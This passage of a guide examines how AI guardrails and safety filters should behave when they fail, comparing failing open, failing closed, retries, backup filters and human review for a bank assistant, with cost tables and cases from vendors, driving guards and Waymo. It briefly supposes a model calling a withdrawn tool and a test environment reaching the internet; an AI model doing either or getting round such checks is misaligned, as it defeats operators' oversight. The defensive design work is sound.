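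Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that Google's platform for building agents skips screening and continues if Model Armor is unavailable in the region, is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. But permission and quota problems produce errors when the operator has set Model Armor to block violations, and a request that names a missing template fails. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool company Promptfoo, warns that a response without a block signal does not prove that screening took place. It recommends turning on logging and counting skipped checks separately from clean results.

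Smaller suppliers often choose the opposite default:

- LangWatch refuses a request if its gateway cannot complete the check. It returns a different error code when the checking service is unreachable than when the check itself reports an error.
- Acteon, which can put a language-model check in front of automated actions, denies the action. Its documentation argues that operators who turn on a safety check expect it to block anything it cannot examine.
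- LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes another guard for the same gateway as Cygnal, but this one fails closed. An operator who replaces one with the other could reverse the system's behaviour during an outage without changing any setting on purpose.
- Fiddler has two defaults for its guardrail. The gateway blocks requests if it cannot reach Fiddler, but lets them through if Fiddler is reachable and one of its internal checks times out.

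The bank should therefore set the behaviour explicitly for each check and each kind of failure. Even the strictest setting has no effect on a path where no check runs, such as file uploads in AISIX.

### The case for each response

**Failing open and logging the request** keeps the service running and lets staff review the unchecked requests later. It suits cases where a miss does little harm or someone can undo the harm. It is a poor choice for refunds because the money may be gone before anyone reads the log.

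**Failing closed** is the natural choice for payments and access to private data. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that errors that open an unwanted path go unnoticed in normal use, because ordinary users rarely try to gain improper access. A wrongly refused customer will often complain, so failing closed tends to make a silent failure noticeable. But refusals can also do harm. A customer who cannot freeze a stolen card may lose more money than the filter was likely to save.

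**Retrying** often works after a brief network fault, but it doesn't help when a document is too long or the language is unsupported. Retries also add to the load on a filter that may have failed because it was overloaded, so the bank should limit their number and wait longer before each new attempt. The program should retry only when it received no valid verdict, because retrying after an "unsafe" verdict would give a harmful request more chances to pass.

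**The system can switch to another check.** The bank could send the message to a second filter, or translate it into English and use the English filter. This offers some protection without refusing everyone, provided the bank has measured the second check's error rates on these kinds of messages.

**The system should withdraw only the risky capability.** An assistant can keep answering questions about opening hours while the refund tool is off. It can read a customer's transactions without changing them, or show approved text instead of writing its own answer. The system can also block a single action. When a tool guardrail finds a violation, OpenAI's library by default rejects that tool call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem. A stricter setting stops the whole run.

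**Delay.** Most refunds can wait an hour for the check to recover, but a request to freeze a card must be handled immediately. A system can also act cautiously while it waits. Kim and colleagues suggest that a robot's fast physical safety layer make conservative adjustments while a slower model finishes evaluating the plan.

**Asking a person** makes sense for a small number of important decisions, if the reviewer can see the evidence. Anthropic uses this fallback in Claude Code, where sessions that would have used auto mode start in manual mode if auto mode is unavailable. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the tool also returns to asking the user after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This fallback may offer less protection than the classifier, since Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

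### Comparing the costs

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 0.1% of them harmful, and its filter normally catches 90% of the harmful ones. The filter is invalid for 0.5% of requests, or 5,000 a day. If harmful requests are as common among these as elsewhere, five are harmful and 4,995 are harmless.

A working filter would catch an average of 4.5 of the five harmful requests per day. Failing open lets all five through. Failing closed stops all five but also blocks 4,995 harmless requests. Failing closed is therefore better than failing open if letting one harmful request through does more harm than wrongly blocking 999 harmless ones (4,995 / 5).

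More generally, let h be the share of unchecked requests that are harmful. Failing closed is cheaper if:

cost of one harmful request / cost of one wrong block > (1 − h) / h

| Share of unchecked requests that are harmful | Fail closed if one harm costs more than |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 wrong blocks |
| 0.1% | 999 wrong blocks |
| 1% | 99 wrong blocks |
| 2% | 49 wrong blocks |
| 10% | 9 wrong blocks |

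The 2% row corresponds to an earlier example, in which 10% of all harmful requests were out of scope. Here, the 5,000 unchecked requests would include 100 harmful ones a day, and failing closed would be worthwhile at about a twentieth of the original threshold.

The bank can't learn h from the invalid check, so it would have to audit a sample of unchecked requests. It should also expect h to rise if people discover that a certain kind of message goes through unchecked.

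The number of unchecked requests does not appear in the formula. A longer outage makes both choices more harmful, but doesn't affect which is less harmful as long as each additional block does the same amount of harm. The timing still matters for other responses. If traffic is steady, 5,000 unchecked requests could come from a single outage of about seven minutes, and a delay might solve the problem. They could also be long documents that arrive throughout the day, which a delay would not help.

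A system usually has options besides failing open and failing closed. Suppose the bank has a second filter that catches 60% of the harmful unchecked requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that 500 of the 5,000 requests ask for a refund, including four of the five harmful ones. The table shows the total damage from each response, measured in wrong blocks, for different severities of harm. It counts customers who lose the refund tool as fully blocked, although they would still get answers to their questions.

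| Response | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Cost if one harm equals 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 5 | 0 | **50** | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Use the second filter | 2 | 250 | 270 | **450** | 2,250 | 20,250 |
| Withdraw the refund tool | 1 | 496 | 506 | 596 | **1,496** | 10,496 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 4,995 | 4,995 | 4,995 | 4,995 | **4,995** |

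Each response is best at one of these values for how bad a harm is. Withdrawing the refund tool is best across a wide range, when one harm is as bad as about 250 to 4,500 blocks, because it targets the requests that can do the most damage. The bank will not know exactly how bad a harm is, but it may be able to tell which range applies.

Asking a person about all 5,000 requests would take 83 hours a day at one minute each, or more than ten full-time shifts.

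Some suppliers recommend different settings for different types of deployment. Cisco's *Fail modes*, a documentation page for its agent security software, recommends failing open on developers' laptops and on machines that build software. For live systems used by one customer, its recommendation depends on how strict the requirements are. Choosing a setting by deployment type is a reasonable starting point, but a single deployment can include both harmless and dangerous actions. The bank's assistant would need one setting for answering questions about opening hours and another for issuing refunds.

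### Why a fallback needs preconditions of its own

Developers of automated cars face the same problem when a car cannot safely continue its trip. The car should then reach what they call a "minimal risk condition", a stable state that is usually a stop. How safe it is to stop depends on where the car stops and what is around it.

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, measured in simulation the drawbacks of such caution. Their guard compares each driving command with five rules, such as stopping for red lights and giving way to pedestrians. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the closest command that doesn't. They tested the same driving model with and without the guard on 100 routes with rare hazards in unfamiliar forms.

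| Result on unfamiliar routes | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The share of routes that ran out of time also rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. In one case, the model planned a path into the oncoming lane. No permitted command remained, so the guard stopped the car. The benchmark recorded a timeout instead of a collision, which is better, but on a real road a car stopped in the wrong place could create a new hazard.

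Where hazards were familiar and the model already drove well, the guard lowered the share of routes completed cleanly from 93.3% to 92.3%. The guard can restrict a command but cannot plan a new route. It also depends on the car's perception, so if the sensors miss a pedestrian, the rule about pedestrians will not apply.

A fallback is "not automatically safe", as Or writes in his review of physical AI. A safe stop, a backup controller and a human reviewer are each valid only under their own conditions. A correct decision to stop is also useless if it comes after the action has become irreversible.

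In an example from Kim and colleagues, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes, still holding the pan. A better response would be to slow down, keep at least a metre away from the child instead of the usual 0.3 metres, and put the pan down farther away. If the robot cannot keep that distance, it should ask a person for help.

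The bank's fallbacks can also fail. A second filter in the same data centre as the first will probably go down in the same outage. To translate a message into English, the system must identify it as Hindi, which may be the step that failed. If the bank withdraws the refund tool only by telling the model not to use it, the model may still call it, so the bank should also make the tool itself reject calls.

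If the event that triggers a fallback could also disable it, the bank needs another fallback that depends on different equipment, data or people.

### When too many requests reach the fallback at once

On December 20, 2025, a power outage affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day. Their requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and some of the delays added to congestion.

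Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. They depended on few cars needing help at once, an assumption that weakened as the fleet grew. Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional outages so they hesitate less at such junctions.

The outage may also have threatened the fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that it disrupted mobile networks, which cars need to reach remote staff. The article warned that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency vehicles in an earthquake or fire.

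Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law. Stopping may be reasonable for one car but harmful when a whole fleet does it, so an operator has to test the fallback at fleet scale. Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

The bank could create a similar backlog by sending every unchecked refund to its staff. Suppose an employee can properly review 50 refund requests an hour and normally receives 40. If a check fails for two hours and the employee receives 300 requests an hour during that time, 500 will be waiting at the end. Once the check recovers, the employee can review only ten extra requests an hour, so clearing the backlog takes 50 working hours.

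The employee might instead clear the queue in a day by approving requests without reading them. To prevent this, the bank could limit the queue's length. Once the queue reaches that limit, the system would stop accepting refund requests and either give customers a date to try again or direct them to a branch. The system should never automatically approve a request that has waited too long.

### Users shut out because of their language

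An average block rate doesn't show how the blocks are distributed among customers. If the 5,000 blocked requests are spread evenly, most customers will see an occasional error and try again. If they are all in Hindi, some customers will lose access completely, even though the bank still refuses only 0.5% of requests.

Microsoft has specifically trained and tested its Content Safety models in eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. The service accepts other languages, but Microsoft warns that quality may vary. If an operator failed closed outside those eight, it would exclude speakers of every other language, even where the filter works reasonably well. Failing open would give those speakers less protection and expose others to what the filter misses.

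Neither option is acceptable for long. The bank could offer Hindi speakers approved answers to common questions and access to staff who speak Hindi, while withholding generated answers and refunds through the assistant. It should measure the block rate for each language and set a deadline for having a tested Hindi check, because a temporary restriction without a deadline can easily become permanent.

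The error message also matters, because a customer who reads that their message "violates our policy" may think the bank has accused them of something. "We can't process this in Hindi yet. You can speak to our staff here" is more accurate and gives them something to do. The bank would need to write the error message in Hindi.

### Staff who switch off a check

People may switch off a check that blocks or interrupts them too much, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests. An operator comparing settings should account for how many people will switch each one off. Suppose a strict setting catches 90% of harmful actions, but 30% of teams switch it off. If harmful actions are equally common in every team, it catches 63% overall (0.9 × 0.7). A milder setting that catches 80%, and that only 5% of teams switch off, catches 76%.

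Several cautious checks can also make a system unusable when combined. If ten checks each fail closed on an independent, random 0.5% of requests, together they block about 4.9%. Kim and colleagues describe the same problem in robots, where layers that each apply their strictest rule can make a task impossible. Their recommendation is to let the layer that can handle the risk most precisely make the decision. For the bank, this might mean letting an unchecked question through to the assistant while the refund tool enforces its own limit.

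Staff will still need to override a check sometimes, and a controlled override is better than an improvised one. Cisco's software lets a user change the failure setting for a single session, and its documentation advises against leaving such a change in place for long. The bank could require a name and a reason for every override, limit each one to a single check, and end it automatically after an hour. Frequent overrides would suggest that the check needs repair.

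### A decision table

The bank can record its choices next to the preconditions of each check. The last column matters because the first response may also fail.

| What has failed | First response | What that response needs | If that also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input filter times out | Retry once, then use a second filter | A tested filter that runs on separate equipment | Show approved texts and turn off all tools except card freezing |
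| An uploaded document is longer than any in the tests | Check it in segments | A measured false alarm rate for whole documents | Ask the customer to type a short question |
| There is no tested filter for the message's language | Translate the message and use the English filter | Tests of the whole route, including translation | Offer approved texts and staff who speak the language |
| The fee schedule is out of date | Look up the fee in the payment database | A current database and the right customer account | Say that the fee is unavailable and refer the customer to staff |
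| The transaction database is unavailable | Withdraw the refund tool but keep answering general questions | A block inside the tool itself | Disconnect the tool from the payment system |
| The approval queue is full | Stop accepting refunds and give customers a date | A queue limit and an accurate message | Send staff from another department |
| The model has changed since the last test | Return to the previous version | A stored copy or continued access from the supplier | Turn off tools until the retest is complete |
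| A test environment can reach the internet | Stop the run | A person or program that can cut the connection without the model's help | Shut down the machines |

Each row needs an owner, and someone must have the authority to take the action in the last column, even at night or on a public holiday. The table should also include the condition for returning to normal. A filter that answers one request after an outage may fail again a minute later, so the bank could require it to pass a round of known-answer tests before normal operation resumes.

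### A drill for the fallback

An operator can't tell from a settings page whether a fallback works. The bank could test it every three months and after any change to the tools, using test accounts that cannot move real money:

1. Make the check fail in several ways. Stop it, slow it down, misspell the model's name in its settings, and have it return a score of 1.2. Then send it valid-looking text that breaks a precondition, such as a Hindi message or an overlong letter.
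2. Send harmful and harmless items through every route, and confirm that the program records "not validly checked" for each one.
3. Try to carry out the forbidden action. If the refund tool is supposed to be off, call it directly instead of relying on the assistant's statement that refunds are unavailable.
4. Disable the first fallback and confirm that the second one takes over.
5. Repeat the test at the busiest hour's volume, with staff answering the requests that reach them.
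6. Restore the check. Confirm that it is running again, that the backlog is shrinking and that every temporary override has ended.

Staff should record how long the system took to respond, how many harmful items got through and how many harmless ones it blocked, with separate figures for each language. For actions such as refunds, they should count a block as successful only if it came before the money left. For robots, Or similarly proposes measuring the share of invalid actions that a guard stops before the robot is committed to them.

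A busy team is most likely to skip the fifth step, because it requires planning and takes staff away from customers. A test with ten refund requests would show that they reach the right employee, but not what happens when 300 arrive every hour. Similarly, Waymo's smaller outages had not revealed the backlog that formed when a third of the city lost power.
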